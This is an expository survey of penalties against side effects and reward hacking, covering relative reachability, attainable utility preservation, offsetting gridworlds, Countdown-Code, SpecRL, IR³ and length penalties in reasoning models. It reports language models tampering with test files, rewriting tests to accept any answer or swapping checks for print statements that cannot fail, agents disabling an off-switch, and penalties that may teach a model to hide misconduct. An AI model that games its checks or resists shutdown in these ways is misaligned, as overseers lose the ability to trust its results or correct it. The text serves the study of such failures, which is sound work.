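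r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ is a baseline state, such as the one the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight.

Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, depends on which states the agent can still reach. In a world without chance events, the reachability of state y from state x is

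R(x; y) = γᵣᴺ,

where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If there is no route, the reachability is zero. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Suppose a world has 100 states, 40 of which contain an intact vase, and γᵣ is 1. Breaking the vase makes those 40 states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.4.

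A simpler penalty would measure only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible change receives the maximum value of 1, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. This measure failed with every baseline in a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every push was irreversible, so pushing the box into a corner received the same penalty as pushing it somewhere harmless. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach, and with this penalty the agent chose the harmless push.

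Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get under that function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

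PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent learns from the reward

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose an agent could get a return of 10 from each of two auxiliary functions after waiting. An action changes these returns to 4 and 11. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by the original total of 20 and multiplying by λ gives a loss of 0.35λ. Designers hope that an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can also still pursue the one they meant. In one gridworld, five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

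AUP penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that is about to be switched off can increase its future returns by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

### A baseline that rewards undoing the task

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but this penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never return to the starting state. With this baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the dish off the belt, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

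With an inaction baseline, the penalty measures how far the world differs from how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a customer eats sushi that they would have eaten anyway, for example, the agent is not penalized. But this baseline creates an incentive for offsetting, in which the agent does the task, collects the reward and then undoes the result to reduce the penalty.

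In the gridworld that demonstrates offsetting, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the penalty is β for each such step and 18 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe then returns 50 − 18β. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks 4 steps after the rescue, the return is 50 − 4β, which is higher for any positive β.

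The experiments supported this reasoning. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best true performance, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. With discounted relative reachability and an inaction baseline, the best result was 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The side-effect penalty therefore caused the damage it was meant to prevent.

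With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability avoided offsetting in this world. The agent can always put the vase back, so every state that the baseline can reach remains reachable, and the rescue incurs no penalty to offset. With discounting, the rescue does incur a penalty, because the broken-vase states are a few steps further away after it.

Offsetting is hard to see in the training reward. The agent earns the task reward for rescuing the vase, and its penalty is low because the vase broke afterwards. Both groups of researchers detected offsetting with a separate performance score that the agent never received. For a real robot, the equivalent check is to inspect the result some time after the robot has collected its reward.

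### Comparing one step at a time

Turner and colleagues removed the incentive for offsetting by using a stepwise inaction baseline in AUP, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, say by β, and the intact vase is then part of the new baseline. If the agent then leaves the vase alone, its return is 50 − β. Putting the vase back is another change, which lowers the return to about 50 − 2β.

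A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it finally breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted on that step, so the agent escapes the penalty. Turner and colleagues work out a similar case for an off-switch that the agent has two steps to disable. Under the one-step formula, an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing the agent's future with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996.

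The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several more steps, once from the state after the action and once from the state after waiting, and compare the outcomes. The vase then breaks in only one of the simulations. Turner and colleagues compared the outcomes at a single later time step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

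Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner (Options), bump into a person (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), put a rescued vase back on the belt (Offset) or stop a pallet already on its way to someone (Interference).

| Agent | Gridworlds where it fell short of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
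| Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Correction, Offset |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | Offset |
| AUP that penalises only losses | Correction |
| AUP without a model for simulating delayed effects | Correction |
| AUP with a stepwise baseline and simulated delays | none |

Most of the failures result from the choice of baseline or of which changes to penalize. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as full AUP. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, relative reachability with a stepwise baseline avoided both offsetting and interference.

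Increasing the penalty weight λ could not replace the simulation of delayed effects. Without that simulation, AUP left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those weights it also never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the run and brings every auxiliary return to zero, which incurs a penalty of exactly λ. Since the goal is worth 1, the agent would get 1 − λ for reaching it, which is negative when λ is above 1.

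### What a stepwise baseline still misses

The successful agents in these tests had perfect models of very small worlds, and a real robot would not have a perfect model of its world. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also works, without losing task performance, in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. This is evidence that the method scales beyond gridworlds, but the environments are still simulated.

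How "doing nothing" is defined also matters. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. The agent can therefore spill the coffee without a penalty, because the baseline already includes the spill. In a better baseline, the car would keep following the road, but that requires a separate definition of safe inaction for each task.

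*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that neither inaction baseline always represents a safe policy, and that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door on its way through a house should usually close it again. A stepwise baseline then includes the open door, so closing it can incur a second penalty. A designer who switches to a stepwise baseline to protect the vase may therefore get a robot that leaves doors open.

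Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalise one action repeatedly and never penalises the agent for doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a method must detect undesirable outcomes when they happen. If a vase is counted as safe because the agent rescued it, and the check is not repeated, the guarantee does not cover the vase breaking later.

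*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation instead of penalising them in training. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them. This lets researchers look for harmful actions without carrying them out, but the results depend on how accurately the model imitates the tools.

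## Penalties aimed at a known exploit

Penalties on effort, computation or side effects apply to everything a controller does, including the task itself. A designer who knows about an exploit can penalise that behaviour instead. In the earlier example, no weight on complexity could discourage exploit B. Suppose a detector recognises B every time and subtracts λ from its reward. B then earns 11 − λ while the intended behaviour still earns 10, so the intended behaviour earns more whenever λ is above 1. λ has no upper limit, because the intended behaviour never triggers the detector.

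This penalty does not affect exploit A, which earns 12. A targeted penalty works only on behaviour the designer can name and detect, whereas a complexity penalty can discourage a wasteful exploit that nobody has noticed.

### Dirt under a rug

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Hilda Osei tests a targeted penalty on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves on a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty and can't distinguish a clean cell from a covered one. The true reward is the number of units that reach the bin.

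Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, with 40 steps per run. One covered any dirt it reached, and the other took dirt to the bin. Their average proxy scores were 24.0 and 23.9, but their true scores were 0 and 3.6. The sensor therefore provides almost no training signal in favor of cleaning.

A neural controller trained on the proxy alone, on one fixed layout, scored 23 on the proxy but had a true score of 0. It covered two units of dirt and delivered none. Osei trained a second controller with a penalty of λ = 2 for each unit it covered and for any unit it was still carrying when the run ended. This controller also scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

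### Exact accounting

In this small world, the cost equals the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. Four things can happen to a unit of dirt.

| Outcome | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

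In every row, the proxy gain equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up all the dirt gives

P = T + C,

where P is the total rise in the proxy over a run, T is the true reward and C is the total cost. Leaving aside discounting and the shaping terms that Osei used to speed up learning, the penalised return is

P − λC = T − (λ − 1)C.

At λ = 2, the robot gains 1 for each unit it delivers and loses 1 for each unit it covers or fails to deliver. If λ is below 1, covering still increases the return, so a robot with no time for another delivery would cover any dirt it could reach. At λ = 1, the return equals the true reward.

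Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the true reward, T, during training. But a designer who can measure C exactly can also calculate T by subtracting C from P, so building a perfect detector for both exploits in this environment is no easier than measuring the true reward.

As with the collision penalty for self-driving cars, a penalty weight λ that suits a trained robot may keep a robot that is still learning from attempting the task. If the learning robot delivers a unit with probability q, the average reward for picking one up is 1 − λ(1 − q). This is positive only when q is above 1 − 1/λ, which is 50 percent at λ = 2 and 90 percent at λ = 10.

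The penalty for undelivered dirt applies only at the last step, so discounting weakens it. With Osei's γ = 0.95, a robot that picks up a unit 14 steps before the end and never delivers it gains 1 immediately and later loses 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. Carrying the dirt for the rest of the run therefore scores slightly better than leaving it on the floor, although delivering it scores better than either. The penalised robot did finish with a unit undelivered, which contradicts Osei's description of the policy as free of abandonment. It covered nothing, yet its total cost was 1.

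The published figures for the first robot are also inconsistent. Twenty cells look clean at the start, so a final score of 23 is a gain of 3, but Osei reports a gain of 2 and a cost of 2. If the robot picked up a third unit and never delivered it, both the gain and the cost would be 3, and the identity would still hold.

### A cap on the cost

The identity also provides a guarantee. If the cost can never exceed K in any run, then

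T = P − C ≥ P − K.

With K = 1, a run that raises the proxy by 3 must include at least two real deliveries. A weighted penalty discourages covering dirt, but it can't guarantee that this holds in every run. The bound doesn't guarantee a clean room, however, because a robot that never moves satisfies it with a proxy gain of zero and no deliveries.

Osei derived this bound but did not train a robot under a cap. Osei suggests enforcing a cap by blocking further exploits, or by ending the run, once the count reaches K. With either method, a robot that has covered K units may also be carrying one when the run ends, which would bring the cost to K + 1. The robot can carry only one unit, so limiting it to K − 1 covers would keep the cost within K.

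### Demonstrations and longer training

The two robots' training also differed in ways other than the penalty. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Half of every training batch for the penalised robot came from 20 demonstration runs in which a hand-written policy took dirt to the bin. Osei added the demonstrations because covering takes a single action, which random exploration finds easily, whereas a delivery requires a long sequence of correct actions.

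The demonstrations seem to have mattered a lot. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote them in the robot's memory, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. To isolate the effect of the penalty, Osei would also have to train a robot with the demonstrations and 800 episodes but no penalty.

The result also comes from a single layout, so it may not carry over to others. The identity doesn't depend on the layout but does depend on the rules. If the robot could carry several units of dirt at once, for example, a penalty applied only once for undelivered dirt would understate the gap.

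### A detected hack that still earns reward

*Countdown-Code* tests a targeted penalty on language models, which can solve a number puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it. The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model in the study. It first learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated, from a set of about 15,600. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then raised its hacking rate from almost zero to over 96 percent.

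The penalised reward is

- 1 if the model solves the puzzle and passes the test,
- 1 − p if it passes the test without solving the puzzle,
- 0 if it fails the test.

The researchers tried p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three brought hacking below 20 percent while the true reward kept improving during training, and larger penalties worked better. Telling the model in its prompt not to tamper reduced hacking even faster, but the stricter of two such instructions drove the true reward to zero, so a low hacking rate alone does not show that a model is doing the task.

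Even at p = 0.75, a detected hack earns 0.25 and an honest failure earns nothing. If the model has a 10 percent chance of solving a puzzle, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average, which is less than the hack. A model that has a 78 percent chance of success and tampers only when it gets stuck earns an average of 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.835, compared with 0.78 if it never tampers. The best policy under this reward therefore includes some hacking for any p below 1.

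The training algorithm, GRPO, makes this problem worse on hard puzzles. The model attempts each puzzle eight times, and GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven attempts fail and the eighth tampers with the test, the eighth gets the same relative score whether its reward is 1 or 0.25, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. (This ignores a small reward for correct formatting.) On a puzzle the model never solves honestly, the size of the penalty makes no difference until p reaches 1. If p were above 1, a detected hack would score worse than a failure, but the researchers did not try this.

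The penalty may have worked as well as it did because the model could solve most of the puzzles. It also reduced a form of cheating that it did not target. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cheating usually meant writing code that returned the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that another language model judged to be cheating fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty in the puzzle training increased. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, the share fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The improvement on HumanEval is encouraging but incomplete, since the share was only 0.03 before any of this training.

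### Removing the bad examples

*Countdown-Code* achieved its highest true reward, about 0.78, by removing the cheating solutions from the imitation data rather than by adding a penalty. The reinforcement learning that followed was the same as before, and hacking stayed near zero. The removed solutions made up 1.2 percent of the data, fewer than 200 examples.

Filtering requires an exact check of the true reward only once, on a fixed set of examples, while the penalty requires a check on every attempt during training, though that check can take less work. In this environment, a model can't pass the test dishonestly without editing one of the two files, so comparing them with the originals reveals the tampering.

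Filtering can remove only what a model would have learned from those examples. Two of the eight models in the study, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack through reinforcement learning without seeing any of the imitation data, so a designer would need another measure for models like these.

### Penalties on the form of an answer

Detectors for written reasoning are less certain than a file comparison. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two small language models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The models had to put their reasoning in one marked block and their answer in another. Some responses stated the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside the block. Their composite reward penalises both:

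R = 1.0 × R_binary − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structural.

R_binary is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. To calculate P_answer, a separate language model converts the reasoning into a list of numbers and compares it with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

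| Model and test questions | Violation rate without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same dataset | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, different dataset | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same dataset | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, different dataset | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The penalties helped Qwen on both sets of questions, but on the unfamiliar set they increased Llama's violations and lowered its accuracy. Tarek and Beheshti attribute Llama's result to the broader knowledge those questions require. The experiment used only 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each dataset, so some of the differences may be noise.

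The violation rates also come from the same two detectors that supplied the penalties. A response could avoid both penalties by padding the reasoning block with medical phrases and guessing the answer. When Tarek and Beheshti varied the detection thresholds, the overall violation rate was 0.13 without the penalties and 0.02 with them. Almost all of these violations were text placed before the reasoning block. The rate of answers without reasoning was at most 0.01 even without the penalties, so in that test the penalties mainly improved the layout.

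Fifteen people also compared responses, and they preferred those of the penalised Llama model to those of the original. This is a more independent check, but the original model had received no fine-tuning, so the preference could reflect the fine-tuning instead of the penalties.

### Descriptions that say nothing

An exploit can also be a correct but empty answer. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program does. A tool called a verifier can prove that a program satisfies its specification. But every program satisfies the specification "true", so a model could pass the verifier by writing specifications with no content.

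The reward has four parts. The model earns 0.05 for producing usable code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. The last part, worth up to 0.50, depends on the share of false outputs that the specification rejects. For example, the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is 5, so a good specification of a program that finds the largest number should reject 3, 14 and 100.

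Huang and colleagues give empty specifications a reward of zero because they would otherwise earn 0.50 for passing the verifier, more than the 0.20 given to a meaningful attempt that compiles but fails verification.

| Specification | Reward without the rule | Reward with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, but fails verification | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Empty, passes verification | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weak, passes and rejects 1 of 4 false outputs | 0.625 | 0.625 |
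| Stronger, passes and rejects 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The known exploit now earns less than an honest failure, unlike a detected hack in Countdown-Code. But a rule against empty statements may miss a nearly empty one. The program in the paper's example returns −1 for an empty list, so "the result is at least −1" is always true and would rule out none of the example's four false outputs. If the rule missed it, this specification would still earn 0.50. The fourth part of the reward reduces the incentive to stop there, because a specification earns more for each additional false output it rejects.

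The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved on programs it had not trained on. Its specifications rejected 24.30 percent of false outputs, up from 18.15 percent, and the share of specifications that passed the verifier almost doubled, to 10.40 percent. Huang and colleagues did not train a model without the zero-reward rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

They did test the other parts of the reward on a smaller model. Removing the reward for passing the verifier raised the share of rejected outputs from 22.24 to 29.42 percent, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects every output, including the correct one, would score very well on the remaining test, so the two parts of the reward guard against opposite exploits.

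### Learning a penalty from examples

A designer may recognise an exploit without being able to write a rule for it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) learn the penalty from examples. They compare a language model's answers before and after training on a proxy reward based on human preferences. They then train a new reward model to tell the two sets of answers apart, which gives an estimate of what the original training rewarded.

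They then split this estimated reward into a sum of many features, such as one that responds to repetition. A set of answers that people have labelled as hacked shows which features to penalise. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward of those answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. The new training reward is

R_clean − η × R_hack,

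where R_hack is the contribution of the suspicious features, R_clean is the contribution of the rest, and η is the penalty's weight.

| Training reward | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| With a length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% |
| R_clean only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| R_clean − η × R_hack | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

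The gold reward is a separate measure that stands in for the true reward. The refusal rates come from a different experiment, on a model that had learned to be overcautious. That model refused harmful requests about as often with the learned penalty (91.2 percent) as under the original proxy (89.8 percent).

In this rare direct comparison, the targeted penalty did much better than the general one. The comparison is uneven, though, because a length penalty needs no labelled examples and excessive caution is not mainly a matter of length. No longer rewarding the suspicious features accounted for about 86 percent of the reduction in the gap between proxy and gold reward, and penalising them accounted for the rest.

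Beigi and colleagues say about 100 to 500 labelled examples are enough. They acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, which limits the method's use against unexpected exploits.

### Exploits missing from the list

Two models can exploit the same task in different ways. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples of cheating, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A detector that monitored only the test file would have caught almost every hack by the 7B model and none by the 3B model.

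The exploit can also change during training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two language models rewrite the tests for programming problems. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs still failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems instead. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. A detector based on the early attempts might have looked for altered checks and missed the print statements.

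The return to hacking depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that counted in each update, the honest phase became shorter. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Making honest success easier can discourage an exploit that nobody has listed, but it was not enough for the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer problems.

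### When the detector is wrong

Detector errors bring back the limits on the penalty's weight. Suppose the detector flags a fraction d of exploits and wrongly flags a fraction f of runs with the intended behaviour. The average penalty is λd for the exploit and λf for the intended behaviour. If the exploit earns ΔR more than the intended behaviour, the designer needs

λ > ΔR/(d − f),

and the detector must flag exploits more often than honest runs. If doing nothing earns zero and never triggers the detector, λ must also be below R/f, where R is the reward for the intended behaviour. For exploit A, ΔR is 2 and R is 10.

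| Exploits flagged | Honest runs flagged | λ must be above | λ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | no limit |
| 90% | 5% | 2.4 | 200 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 | 33.3 |
| 30% | 26% | 50 | 38.5 |

No weight works in the last row, even though the detector does slightly better than chance.

Wu and Tang compared penalties based on two imperfect detectors. The first was another language model, which judged whether each attempt appeared to exploit the test. The second measured how strongly the trained model's internal activity resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. They derived that pattern from pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to programming. They used two versions of the second penalty. One subtracted an amount from the reward, and the other multiplied the reward by a factor that shrank as the resemblance grew.

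| Training of Phi-4-mini | Hacking rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the earlier point about honest failures. A successful hack earns 3.5, and an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. If a hack's shortcut score is one standard deviation above the group's average, the subtractive penalty reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the honest failure earns. The multiplicative penalty reduces it to −1.6. At half the multiplicative weight, the hack would earn 0.94, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0 percent of the time.

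The multiplicative penalty can also punish honest attempts. At the weight that worked, any attempt with an above-average shortcut score loses all its reward, even if every attempt in the group is honest. This did little measurable harm when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini without access to the tests. The model solved 15.0 percent of problems with the penalty and 15.2 percent without it. Subtracting the shortcut score instead lowered that to 12.7 percent.

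Penalising detected misconduct can also teach a model to hide it. A hacking rate measured with the same detector would then fall, just as it would if the misconduct had stopped.

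## Penalties on length and computation in language models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes, which is a word or part of a word, takes computation that costs money. A penalty on tokens therefore resembles the energy penalty on a walking robot. It measures a resource the model actually uses, but the model can also reduce the penalty by giving up on the task.

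### Why correct answers get long

Developers often train language models on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a right answer then gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Suppose 2,000 tokens of extra checking raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 percent. The reward favours the extra checking because it doesn't depend on the number of tokens used.

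Rewarding only correctness does not penalise long answers, but it does not always make answers longer. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with this reward, its average output on the maths test MATH-500 fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, with no loss of accuracy. The cap of 8,192 thinking tokens during training may have contributed. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that training with a short cap may shorten a model's answers by itself, so a fair test of a length penalty needs a comparison model trained with the same cap.

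Other rewards favour length directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe wordiness as a surface feature that can earn high scores from reward models trained on human preferences. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model named the emotions it detected, and its score ignored synonyms, so listing more emotion words carried no penalty and improved the chance of including the right one. The length penalty in that study prevents this exploit, whereas length penalties in maths models usually discourage computation.

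### Formulas for a length penalty

The simplest scheme subtracts a fixed amount per token from right answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it as

R = 1 − γℓ for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

where ℓ is the number of tokens and γ is the weight, not a discount factor.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target length n in the prompt. Their first reward is

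r = c − α|n − ℓ|,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At their α of 0.0003, an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. A model that needs 500 tokens but has a target of 3,000 therefore gains by padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can fill such a target with repetition.

Their second reward treats n as a maximum:

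r = c × clip(α(n − ℓ) + 0.5, 0, 1).

The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer of exactly n tokens earns 0.5, a shorter right answer earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length.

The model trained with exact length targets scored about 1 percent below a comparison model, which was the same base model trained with the same context limit but no targets. The model trained with maximum lengths matched the comparison model. On maths questions, average output length was within about 3 percent of the exact target, but on unfamiliar subjects it missed by 20 to 40 percent. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards in turn, for about 300 steps on exact targets and then about 100 on maximum lengths.

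A milder penalty starts only near the length limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which lists the training system *DAPO* (2025) among the users of length penalties, adds this term to the reward for right answers:

clip((L_max − ℓ)/L_cache − 1, −1, 0).

With L_max at 14,000 tokens and L_cache at 2,000, the length penalty is zero up to 12,000 tokens, −0.5 at 13,000 and −1 from 14,000 onwards. In a comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours, it was no better than interrupting the model's thinking at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens.

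### The effect on easy and hard questions

Peng and colleagues compared several schemes on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and AIME25 comes from a difficult maths competition. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME25 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
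| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| Their method, DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

They argue that a fixed penalty cuts necessary reasoning on hard questions and is too weak on easy ones. Their results don't fit this well. Compared with training on correctness alone, the fixed penalty removed most of the tokens on the easy questions, and it lowered accuracy by 9 points on the easier benchmark, GSM8K, but by 1.7 points on the harder one, AIME25.

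DDCA compares the length of each right answer only with other right answers to the same question. It then multiplies the length term by the share of attempts that were right, so if 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the term has an eighth of its full strength. Part of the case for this design is that wrong answers lower the average against which training judges the length of right ones. But this does not change the difference in reward between a long right answer and a short one, because the algorithm subtracts the same average from both.

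*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also weakens the penalty on correct answers when the model rarely solves the question. Its training included about 24,000 programming tasks that rewarded the model for passing tests. The penalty counts every token in an output, so a model could shorten its reasoning and still write a needlessly complicated program. To discourage that, a designer would have to measure the program itself, as parsimony pressure does in genetic programming.

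### When giving up scores better

Suppose the reward is c − λℓ, with λ at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. On a hard question, a long attempt takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds with probability p. A quick guess takes 200 tokens and is right with probability q. Their average rewards are

p − 0.40 for the long attempt, and q − 0.01 for the guess.

If the guess is never right, a model with a 30 percent chance of success averages −0.10 for trying and −0.01 for a short wrong answer. Setting the two averages equal gives the break-even probability,

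p = q + λ(ℓ_long − ℓ_short) = q + 0.39.

Applying the penalty only to right answers lowers this threshold. The long attempt then earns an average reward of 0.60p and the guess earns 0.99q, so they are equal when p = 1.65q.

| Chance that a guess is right | Break-even if every answer pays | Break-even if only right answers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 0% |
| 5% | 44% | 8% |
| 25% | 64% | 41% |

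The last row could represent a multiple-choice question with four options. Even if wrong answers carry no penalty, thinking scores better than guessing only if the model has at least a 41 percent chance of success.

Giving up is sometimes the right choice. If λ reflects what a token actually costs the operator, relative to the value of a correct answer, then a 30 percent chance of being correct does not justify using 8,000 tokens. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalizes the length of wrong answers to discourage a model from wasting tokens on questions it cannot solve. But the reward above treats "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer of the same length identically. Designers may also choose λ because it shortens answers, in which case the break-even point does not reflect the value of a correct answer.

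The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method called Autothink that instead increases the reward for a wrong answer with its length, to encourage more thorough attempts. A model with no chance of answering correctly can then get a higher reward by padding its answer.

### Collapse during training

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the reward c − 0.3ℓ/L, where L is 8,192 tokens. The last column below shows this reward calculated from each model's MATH-500 results. These values are only rough estimates because the token counts include the final answer as well as the reasoning.

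| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| Penalty on every answer, step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| Penalty on every answer, step 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |
| Brevity bonus for right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 | 0.76 |
| Brevity bonus for right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 | 0.57 |
| Their method, ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 | 0.81 |

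The penalty worked for the first 400 steps, and then the model's answers became too short to solve many of the problems. The break-even calculation does not fully explain this, since the final model scored worse than the model at step 400 even under the penalised reward.

The likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the penalty when every attempt fails, as happened on the hardest puzzles in *Countdown-Code*. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens get relative scores of +1 and −1 whether the penalty's weight is 0.3 or 0.003. On such questions, the model is trained only to write shorter answers.

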